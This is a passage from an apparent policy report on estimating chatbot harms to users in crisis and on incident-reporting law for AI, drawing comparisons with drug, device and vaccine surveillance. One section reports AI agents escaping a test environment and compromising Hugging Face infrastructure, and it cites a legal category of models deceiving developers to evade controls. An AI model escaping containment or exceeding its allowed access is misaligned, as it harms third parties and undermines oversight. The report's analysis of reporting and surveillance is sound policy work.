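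Other steps are rough too. OpenAI described its test conversations as challenging, so its models probably fail less often in ordinary ones. The estimate of 243 million weekly users seems high, since it would be about seven in ten Americans of all ages, and it double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini. Applying the same 0.15% share to both years means the estimated tripling of these conversations comes entirely from the estimated growth in users. Nobody outside the companies knows whether people became more or less likely to confide in a chatbot.

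To allow for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and ran the calculation many times with random errors of about that size. After adjusting for doubt about the direction of each trend, they gave 58.6% weight to "mitigating", 9.8% to "escalating" and 31.6% to no classification. But they drew the errors in harm and exposure independently, although they had calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would make both too high or too low by the same proportion and cancel out of the rate. The improvement therefore depends almost entirely on the grades, and random errors around the grades can't show whether OpenAI's test was a good one.

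The events in the table are also responses rather than injuries, and a person may be unaffected by a bad answer or die after getting acceptable ones. Fewer bad answers plausibly lead to fewer deaths, but how many fewer is unknown. Most of the injury might come from a small number of very long conversations, in which chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken. If so, a model that improved mainly in short conversations would give bad answers much less often but do nearly as much harm.

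### What companies and surveys reveal about use

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are valuable because they come from all of the conversations, which no outsider has. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users with signs of suicidal planning, the company estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

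These numbers mostly reflect who uses ChatGPT, though many news reports presented them as a measure of damage. In a United States government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them whatever its effect. The reported share can even rise because a chatbot has improved, if people in crisis trust it and confide in it more.

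To learn anything about harm, an analyst would have to follow the same people over time and check whether the signs came before or after heavy use, and whether they faded faster with one version of the model than with another. OpenAI has the logs to do this, at least for people who stay logged in, but a single weekly percentage can't show either of these things.

Such a small share is also hard to measure. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of suicidal planning, and the software that scans conversations catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag 0.045% of users correctly and 0.1% by mistake, so the company would report about 0.15%. About two thirds of the users in that figure would have shown no such signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers considerably.

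Anthropic has used a tool called Clio in published studies of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and Clio groups similar summaries. Analysts see only descriptions of groups large enough to protect users' privacy. In June 2025 the company reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. A study of about 1.5 million conversations, published in January 2026, looked for ways Claude might distort a user's judgment. It found a severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations.

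Anthropic's rate of 1 in 1,300, or about 0.08%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness during a week, while Anthropic counted conversations that could mislead someone, whether or not the person was ill. If a person has 50 conversations in a week and shows signs of illness in one, OpenAI counts that person as a case, but the conversation is only one of the 50 they would add to Anthropic's total. Anthropic's measure is closer to what a safety investigator needs, because it describes what the chatbot did. But Claude also judged the conversations, and the study did not follow the users to find out whether anything happened to them.

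Surveys can reach people who use several chatbots or none. Mengesha and colleagues cite three US surveys. In December 2025, 32% of adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice as many as a year earlier. Of those, 72% had used ChatGPT and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. In October 2025, 35% of adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI for mental health support at least once a week. In the spring of 2025, 52% of teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% used them for emotional support.

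Together, these surveys seem to show that more people under 50 seek mental health support from AI every week than adults of all ages have ever asked it about health, which would be odd. The age groups explain some of the difference, and the wording of the questions and how each survey found its respondents may explain the rest. A rate of harm calculated with one survey as the denominator could be several times higher than the rate calculated with another. Repeating the same survey every few months, with questions about hours of use and which product people used, would be more helpful than a larger survey with new wording. Researchers would need to check some of the answers against usage records, because people are poor at remembering how long they spend on their phones.

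### Access to the logs

Chat logs would solve much of the exposure problem, but they contain very private conversations. In November 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers suing it over copyright. OpenAI objected that this would violate the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. Removing names may not be enough, because a neighbour could recognise someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a divorce in one conversation.

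Grouping conversations, as Clio does, protects users' privacy better but makes rare harms harder to find. If analysts may see only groups that include many users, an injury to four people will not appear. The companies also decide which groups to look for and which results to publish.

As a compromise, outside researchers could write the query and the company could run it on its own data. An independent group could define what counts as a conversation that reinforces a delusion, and ask for the number of such conversations by month, age group, model version and length of use. The company would return only the totals. To check them, the researchers could hold test conversations from ordinary accounts and see whether the totals included them, or read a random sample of conversations under strict confidentiality. A company might recognise the test accounts, but this would still be far better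 than relying on press releases.

Users could also donate their logs. A person can usually download their own history and consent to a study of it without the company's permission. But donors are probably unlike other users, and users who have died can't consent, although their families sometimes can.

Researchers can't tell from any version of the logs whether someone ended up in hospital. They would have to link chat accounts to medical records, which requires the identifying details that the other safeguards remove. A trusted third party could do the matching and give researchers a file containing only amounts of use and diagnoses, without names or messages. Even with this arrangement, some people will stop confiding in chatbots if they believe that researchers or insurers might learn what they say, and a few of them may have nobody else to talk to.

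### Harms that did not happen

Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must count net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it prevents. Incident databases, like collections of case reports, can record only the harm AI causes.

Suppose a million people in crisis use a chatbot, and 1,000 of them would attempt suicide without it. The chatbot prevents 60 of those attempts but causes 40 among other users, so there are 980 attempts, 20 fewer than without it. An incident database might record five of the 40 attempts the chatbot caused and none of the 60 it prevented. If the chatbot instead caused 60 attempts and prevented 40, the database might record seven or eight. Its editors could not tell from these counts whether the chatbot had increased or reduced the total number of attempts.

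Even the 60 people may not know they belong in the calculation. The result also depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. If most of them would have talked to no one, the chatbot may do well by comparison, but if they would have called a crisis line, the same conversations may have made things worse.

Comparing an AI system's harms with those of the alternative is difficult even for self-driving cars, where the alternative is a human driver. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-recorded crashes per million miles. Self-driving cars look safer if incidents are counted from news stories (1.67 per million miles, according to Abraham and colleagues) and much more dangerous if they are counted from federal reports (5.4, according to Mengesha and colleagues). Neither comparison is fair, because the news misses most minor crashes and companies have to report some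 that a human driver would never mention to the police. Measuring net harm requires counting the same kind of crash in the same way for human drivers and self-driving cars.

A net benefit would not settle what a company should do, either. The product still injures the 40 people in the example, and the company may be able to protect most of them without losing the benefit to the 60, for instance by ending conversations that have gone on all night. The separate totals matter more for that decision than the difference between them, and reporting only the difference would hide the injuries the company could prevent.

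## Reports that the law requires

OpenAI chose to publish its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and it could stop publishing such figures at any time. In the United States and Europe, by contrast, a drug company that hears of a serious injury in someone who took its medicine must tell the regulator, usually within 15 days. Lawmakers have begun to write similar duties for AI companies, but most of the new rules concern catastrophes and would not cover a death like Bowen Wan's.

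### What drug and device makers must report

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. Amendments in 1962 also required them to report adverse reactions after a drug went on sale, according to *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reporting systems for AI.

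The FDA now gives a drug maker 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, life-threatening reactions, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects, as well as events that would have led to one of these without treatment. An event is unexpected if the drug's labelling does not mention it. Other events go into periodic reports. The deadline starts as soon as the company has an identifiable patient, a person who reported the event, a suspected drug and an adverse event. European law allows 15 days for any serious suspected reaction and 90 days for non-serious ones.

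Device manufacturers in the United States have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would probably cause one of these if it happened again. They have five working days if the public needs urgent protection. Within ten working days, hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

A drug company can't withhold a report just because it believes the drug didn't cause the harm. It has an interest in believing so, and if each company waited until it was convinced, the FDA might never receive enough reports to see a pattern. In return, a report is not an admission under the regulations that the product caused the harm. Device makers, however, may leave out an event if a medically qualified person would reasonably conclude that the device played no part, but they must keep the evidence for that conclusion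 on file.

Companies also have to look for information. Drug makers must have written procedures for handling reports and must review what reaches them from any source, including medical journals. A device maker with an incomplete report must try to get the missing information, for instance by contacting the hospital.

Even so, mandatory reporting depends on people who have no legal duty to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires it. But a manufacturer usually learns of an injury only if a patient, doctor or hospital tells it.

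### Medical devices that contain AI

Makers of medical devices that contain AI, such as software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, already have these duties. Their reports go into an FDA database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). In 2025 Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues searched it for reports about the 823 AI devices that the agency had authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, most of them about two products, a blood glucose meter and a laboratory system that identifies microbes, so hundreds of the devices had no reports.

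Those devices may have been very safe, or their errors may have gone unnoticed. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed has little reason to think the software is faulty.

The reports that do arrive often leave out information an investigator needs. In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices with AI and judged that the AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

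Device reports usually identify a product by its model, lot or serial number, which works well for a batch of faulty pumps. Babic and colleagues argue that this kind of reporting works poorly for AI because software can become less accurate without breaking. For example, a model might do worse after a hospital begins treating patients who are older than those in its training data. Each wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake, and only a comparison of many answers would reveal the decline.

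Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. Alan Balendran and colleagues developed the comparison with pharmacovigilance in 2024. Hospitals are well placed for this work because they can compare an algorithm's predictions with what later happened to the patients. A chatbot company has its users' conversations but seldom learns what happened to the users afterward.

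Hospitals can also report to organisations other than the FDA. ECRI, an American non-profit that studies medical errors and faulty equipment, extended its reporting network to AI in 2026. Reports to such a network come mainly from health care staff, so they are more likely to describe a misread scan than a delusion that developed during conversations with a chatbot. Reporting to ECRI can offer staff some protection because it runs a patient safety organisation, and American law keeps most of what hospitals prepare for such organisations out of lawsuits.

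### AI reporting laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

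Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report a serious incident once they have established a link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026.

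Article 73 formally took effect on that date. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay affects only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

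However, the postponed part of Chapter III includes the article that determines which systems are high-risk. It also requires organisations that use such systems to tell the provider about serious incidents. Another clause exempts most systems already on the market when the new dates arrive, unless their design later changes significantly. So Article 73 probably has little or nothing to apply to before December 2027.

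The second duty, in Article 55, is already in force. It applies to companies whose general-purpose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Signatories also agree to look for incidents, for example in news reports and on social media. The Commission has published a reporting template for these companies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

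California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
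- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely but has a shorter reporting deadline. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

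Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug rules | Drug maker | Serious, unexpected adverse event, whatever the cause | 15 days | FDA | Public database without patients' names |
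| EU Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | Confidential |
| EU Article 55 and code | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential |
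| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | Yearly anonymised summary |
| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | None; a yearly total of crisis referrals | Yearly from July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Posted online |
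| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Office's annual reports |

### One injury under each law

Suppose a man of 40 talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several hours a day over eight months. The company that runs it also built the underlying model. The man comes to believe that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot's replies affirm this belief. He injures himself and spends two weeks in hospital. His sister finds the conversations and sends them to the company.

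If the product were a medicine whose label didn't mention self-harm, the company would have to report the case to the FDA within 15 days of receiving her letter, even if the man had been depressed for years and the company was sure his illness was the cause.

Article 73 would not require a report, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and policing but not conversation or companionship. Some versions of the chatbot might qualify as high-risk for another reason, such as inferring emotions from a user's voice, but the rules for those systems have been postponed to December 2027. If a chatbot counted as high-risk after that, the report would go to the AI Office, which will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

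Article 55 would probably require a report if the man lived in the EU and the model was powerful enough. A hospital stay after self-harm is serious harm to health, and the definition includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Under the code, the company would have 15 days to report, or ten if he had died. But an event is only a serious incident if the AI system led to the harm, so the company has to judge the cause before it knows whether it must report. It could cite the man's depression and conclude that the chatbot did not lead to his self-harm. It could also argue that a duty concerning systemic risk was never meant to cover one person's injury, although the definition refers to the death of "a person".

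SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply because one injury is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and the developer had not lost control of its model. The Illinois law probably would not apply either. The threshold also counts only the victims of a single incident, so 5,000 people who harmed themselves separately over a year would not meet it. Health agencies set up their reporting systems to find this kind of harm, in which each case looks isolated.

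SB 243 is the most relevant law if the chatbot counts as a companion. The law defines companion chatbots by their ability to meet a user's social needs over many conversations, which may cover a general-purpose product. But the yearly total would include the man only if the chatbot had referred him to a crisis service, regardless of whether he was later injured. If a chatbot encouraged a thousand suicidal users and referred none of them, the company would report zero. The total would rise if the company improved its chatbot to recognise more people in danger.

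So the company would probably have to report the injury if the man lived in Lyon, but not if he lived in Los Angeles or New York.

### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident and also informed the EU's AI Office. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the EU AI Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that the Act required even this one. The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think a research exemption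 excludes such tests from the Act. California's loss-of-control category would not cover a break-in that injured nobody.

Anthropic's models were also involved in hacking incidents. Commission officials responded in late July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). By November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

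This shows that reporting to the AI Office can lead to action, even when lawyers dispute the duty to report. But these incidents were easier to discover than an injury at home would be. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test and affected another technology company, so OpenAI did not have to find out whether a stranger had gone to hospital.

### Narrow duties and wider invitations

The main proposals for AI reporting systems combine mandatory and voluntary reports. Gailmard and colleagues would initially require developers to report only a few narrowly defined, severe events, and would let users and other companies report anything else. Regulators would revise the list as they learned more. The California frontier policy report also recommends starting with narrow criteria and combining the two kinds of reporting.

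Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They found that few systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and lead to punishment for the companies that make them. People will not describe their own errors to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems, in which regulators would receive the mandatory reports and perhaps a body without enforcement powers would collect the voluntary ones.

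They also recommend collecting near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A chatbot near miss might be a case where the chatbot suggests a dangerous dose and the user checks it with a pharmacist before taking it. AI companies are well placed to collect near misses because they can often recognise dangerous advice from the transcript alone, without knowing what the user did next. But there would be far too many to report individually. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 4 million failing responses for 2025 on suicide and self-harm alone. Companies could instead report yearly totals for a few defined types of dangerous answer, with a random sample for outsiders to check.

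### How a company would learn of an injury

A duty to report is of little use if the company never hears about the injury. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had gone to the shop or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. This is mildly encouraging for chatbots, since the company that provides the service often also built the model. But the survey covered only people who knew they had a problem with a product. A man with delusions may think the chatbot is the only one who understands him, and his family may not know he uses it.

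Reporting can be nearly complete when several people see the same event. Airlines, airports and air traffic controllers all notice when a plane hits a bird, and one study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The median reporting rate for drug reactions in Hazell and Shakir's review was 6%. Most of the FAA's collision reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Hospitals, poison centres and coroners could similarly report harms from chatbots if their staff routinely asked about chatbot use. Someone would still have to match the injuries they see to the conversations, which the company would hold.

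Reporting duties usually begin when a company "becomes aware" of an incident, which discourages companies from looking for incidents. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous chatbots. One searches its logs for users who mention a suicide attempt and follows up with those who agree to talk, while the other does not look. The first company will have to file many reports and will seem to have the more dangerous chatbot. Drug law reduces this problem by requiring every company to have procedures for collecting reports, and the EU code takes a step in the same direction. An AI law could go further and require a minimum search of the logs, so that companies with similar products would find similar numbers of cases.

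### Too many reports, or the wrong ones

Broad reporting rules can produce more reports than an agency can handle. If each of the roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week who show signs of suicidal planning led to a report, the agency would receive more reports in six months than FAERS had collected by the end of 2025. Reports about the few users whom the chatbot had harmed would be hard to find among the rest.

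Companies interpret vague rules in their own favour. Wei and Heim describe car makers that responded to unclear federal rules by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled its cars for the defect that officials had identified. Precise wording can leave gaps too. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

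These examples support a narrow, precise trigger, but a trigger can be narrowed in different ways. SB 53 limits reports by the size of the disaster. The FDA limits them by how badly each patient is hurt, so one person's hospital stay is enough. An equivalent rule for chatbots might require a report when a user has died or gone into hospital, the company has received a credible account of it, and the user's log from the preceding weeks contains related conversations. The company would not have to decide whether the chatbot was the cause. Such a rule would cover the man in the example and exclude nearly all of the 1.2 million.

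Gailmard and colleagues give safety-critical failures, emergent malicious behaviour and security breaches as examples of what developers should report first. They concede that a narrow list could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms. Individual injuries might then be reported only voluntarily, and under-reporting is worst in voluntary systems. Any workable rule will have to leave injuries that are mild, slow to develop or hard to connect with a chatbot to voluntary reporting. But a death or hospital stay with a chat transcript is at least as well documented as many events that drug companies must report.

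### Liability and candour

A company that reports an injury creates a document that the victim's lawyers could use as evidence against it. Wei and Heim point out that firms expecting a lawsuit may keep fewer records, which makes a reporting law less useful. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

Reformers often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. NASA runs it for the FAA, and because NASA does not regulate airlines, pilots have less to fear from reporting to it. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. A similar programme for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies despite NASA's independence, and some of those withdrew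 because they thought it was ineffective.

AI companies may resemble the railways more than the airlines. They compete intensely, are reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no employee unions to help run such a programme. Immunity would also mean little to chatbot users, who have no professional licence at risk and are more likely to worry about who will read their conversations. But immunity could matter a great deal to an engineer who has seen a dangerous pattern in the logs and fears losing their job for mentioning it.

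Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that would spare a company punitive enforcement if it reported promptly and openly, unless it had been wilfully negligent. Families could reasonably object if this also protected the company from their lawsuits. A compromise would keep the report itself out of court but not the underlying facts. American patient safety law does roughly this, making the analysis a hospital sends to its safety organisation privileged but not the patient's medical record. A similar rule for chatbots would protect the company's account of what went wrong but still let the family demand the transcript.

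Mandatory reporting can also prevent harm by making companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that require firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, possibly because firms improved their security to avoid having anything to report. An AI company with a duty to report hospital stays might likewise become quicker to interrupt conversations that are going badly, but it might also avoid finding out about hospital stays so that it doesn't have to report them.

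### Who would read the reports

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. Gailmard and colleagues contrast this with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Whether such an agency could handle the reports depends on what they contain. If 10,000 serious reports arrived in a year and each took two hours to assess, about 12 full-time staff could do the work. If each came with a transcript that took two days to read, the agency would need more than 90. Two days might not be enough to read the transcripts of someone who used a chatbot as heavily as Wan did. Language models could find the relevant passages, but a person would still have to check them against the medical records.

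Gailmard and colleagues propose using existing agencies to save money. For example, the FDA would continue to receive reports about AI in medical devices, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System would receive reports about aviation. This could fragment reporting. American cybersecurity already has at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies, and some are duplicates. General-purpose chatbots make the problem worse because no agency is clearly responsible for them. The sister in the example would not know whether to write to a health agency, a consumer agency or the police. Wei and Heim mention the US Coast Guard's National Response Center as a possible model. It gives the public one place to report oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and its staff forward each report to the right agency.

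Universities could do some of the analysis. In 1998 American academics and regulators set up a project called RADAR, whose researchers independently investigated individual cases of suspected drug reactions. They identified harms from cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and passive surveillance had missed, in some cases sooner than the FDA had. To do the same for chatbots, researchers would need access to the transcripts, and SB 53 and the EU rules keep the reports they require confidential.

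The reports would still lack a denominator, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, but a law could require companies to supply one. In their periodic safety reports, European drug makers already have to estimate how many patients have taken a medicine. AI companies could, at little expense, file the number of users and hours of use by age group and model version on the same dates as their injury reports.

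## Searching health records for harm from AI

Even if every AI company filed its number of users and hours of use, an agency could not tell from those totals whether the people who fell ill had used the chatbot. For vaccines, agencies answer that question by linking the date of each person's vaccination to records of any later hospital stay. A case counts even if nobody suspected the vaccine or sent in a report. The same approach would work for chatbots if medical records showed who uses them, but so far they hardly ever do.

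### Linked records

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the CDC set up in 1990, joins vaccination records to diagnoses at several large American health care organisations. Suppose 400,000 children in it get a new vaccine and 12 of them have a seizure in the following week. The vaccination record gives the date of exposure, the hospital record gives the outcome, and the membership list gives the denominator, including the 399,988 children who had no seizure. The database also includes unvaccinated members, so an analyst can fill all four cells of the table of exposure against outcome, which case reports leave mostly empty.

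The FDA's Sentinel system does the same for drugs as well as vaccines, largely with insurance claims. Insurers and health systems keep their own data in a common format. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they run it and send back summary results. Outside researchers could query chat logs in much the same way, and Sentinel is evidence that this can work on a large scale.

Counts from records also don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. In October 2026 the US health department announced a plan on vaccine injuries that includes payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). The payments will probably increase the number of reports whether or not the risk changes, but they should have little effect on the number of children whom hospitals treat for seizures.

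Health records have their own faults. Insurance claims are written for billing, and the diagnosis on one may be a doctor's first guess. Claims also take weeks to arrive.

### Testing every week

A new vaccine reaches millions of people within months, so the agency can't wait a year to analyse the data. Since the mid-2000s the Datalink has tested its data weekly. The usual method is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which compares how well two explanations fit the cases so far: that the vaccine adds no risk, and that it multiplies the risk by whatever number fits the data best. If background rates predict μ cases and the records contain *c*, the log-likelihood ratio is

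LLR = *c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

when *c* is larger than μ, and zero otherwise, because the test looks only for increases. With 10 cases expected and 20 observed, LLR = 20 × ln 2 − 10 ≈ 3.9. That makes the observed count about 48 times as likely if the vaccine doubles the risk as it would be if the vaccine did nothing.

The analyst declares a signal if the ratio exceeds a critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the analyst has to calculate this value before surveillance begins, from the accepted chance of a false alarm, the number of looks and the amount of data expected at each. It must be higher than the threshold for a single test because an excess can arise by chance at every look. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated ten times on accumulating data, has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. After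 50 looks, or about a year of weekly tests, the chance is about 32%.

In a single one-sided test at the 5% level, a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of about 1.4 is enough for statistical significance. If the analyst tests continuously until the expected number of cases reaches 20, the critical value rises to about 3.6. Seventeen cases where 10 were expected give an LLR of 2.0, which would be significant in a one-off study but would not raise an alarm under continuous monitoring. Because the agency checks the data every week, it needs a few more cases before it can act.

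MaxSPRT has done fairly well at detecting harms that were already known. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of the method on six years of data from about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs that were expected to be harmless.

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which linked South Korea's national vaccination registry to health insurance claims for more than 43 million people, nearly the whole population. The researchers took background rates from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic changed how people used hospitals, and ran the test month by month as if the vaccination campaign were under way. The test signalled anaphylaxis, a severe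 allergic reaction, at the end of April 2021 and myocarditis at the end of September, both before Korea's regulator acted. It raised no signal for heart attacks or for colonic diverticulitis, a bowel inflammation that the researchers included because no vaccine should cause it.

The timing is less impressive than it sounds, because Jeong and colleagues chose conditions whose connection to the vaccines was already known, and the FDA had added its myocarditis warning in June, three months before the Korean signal. But the absence of false alarms is encouraging, since two of the four conditions could have produced one.

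Changes in record-keeping are harder to deal with than chance. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how the Datalink developed its weekly tests, describes an early trial on whooping cough vaccines. The older, whole-cell vaccine was known to cause more fevers and seizures than its replacement, but in the data it seemed to cause fewer seizures. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, most likely because the health care organisations had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. Old records can also change as insurers add late claims and correct diagnoses, so a case counted in March may be removed by April. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume this doesn't happen.

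Both problems would be worse for chatbots. Psychiatrists have far more reason to mention chatbots in their notes now than they did in early 2023. A weekly test on such notes would almost certainly raise an alarm, but this might only be because news coverage had led psychiatrists to mention chatbots more often.

### Comparing people with themselves

People who use a chatbot for hours a day differ from people who don't in ways that no record captures, such as how lonely they are. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995 to study vaccines, avoids comparing the two groups by including only people who had the event being studied and comparing each person's exposed time with their unexposed time. *Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that anything about a person that stays the same throughout, such as genes or a difficult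 childhood, cancels out even if nobody measured it.

Suppose researchers find 90 people who each had one psychiatric emergency during an observation period of a little over a year, and know which weeks each person used a chatbot heavily.

| | Emergencies | Person-weeks | Per 1,000 person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of heavy use | 30 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Other weeks | 60 | 4,000 | 15 |

The rate ratio is 30 ÷ 15 = 2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.1. Heavy use took up a fifth of the time, so 18 of the 90 emergencies would be expected in those weeks by chance, but there were 30. This calculation assumes that everyone had the same share of heavy weeks. If they didn't, the analyst compares each person's heavy weeks with their other weeks and combines the results in a regression. The two rates don't apply to users in general, since everyone in the study had an emergency.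 To learn how many users in a million are at risk, researchers would again need a denominator from another source.

The method depends on several assumptions, which vaccines mostly satisfy and chatbots mostly strain:

| Assumption | Vaccines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| The exposure, or at least its effect, is temporary | Most side effects occur within days or weeks of a dose | Many people use a chatbot every day, and a belief can outlast the conversation |
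| The event begins abruptly, on a known date | True of a seizure or a blocked bowel | True of an overdose, but not of a delusion that grows over months |
| The event does not change later exposure | Parents may delay a vaccine after a child has had a convulsion | Early symptoms can lead to heavier use, and a doctor may tell a patient to stop |
| The event does not end the observation | Fails if the event is often fatal | Fails for suicide |
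| Events are rare, or repeat events are independent | Usually true | One psychotic episode makes another more likely |

Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every day has no unexposed weeks to compare with exposed ones, and so adds nothing to the estimate. The result then depends on people whose use goes up and down, some of whom use the chatbot more because they are unwell. Researchers could compare each person's heaviest weeks with their ordinary ones. This would bring some daily users back in, but illness would still be the reason for some of the heavy use.

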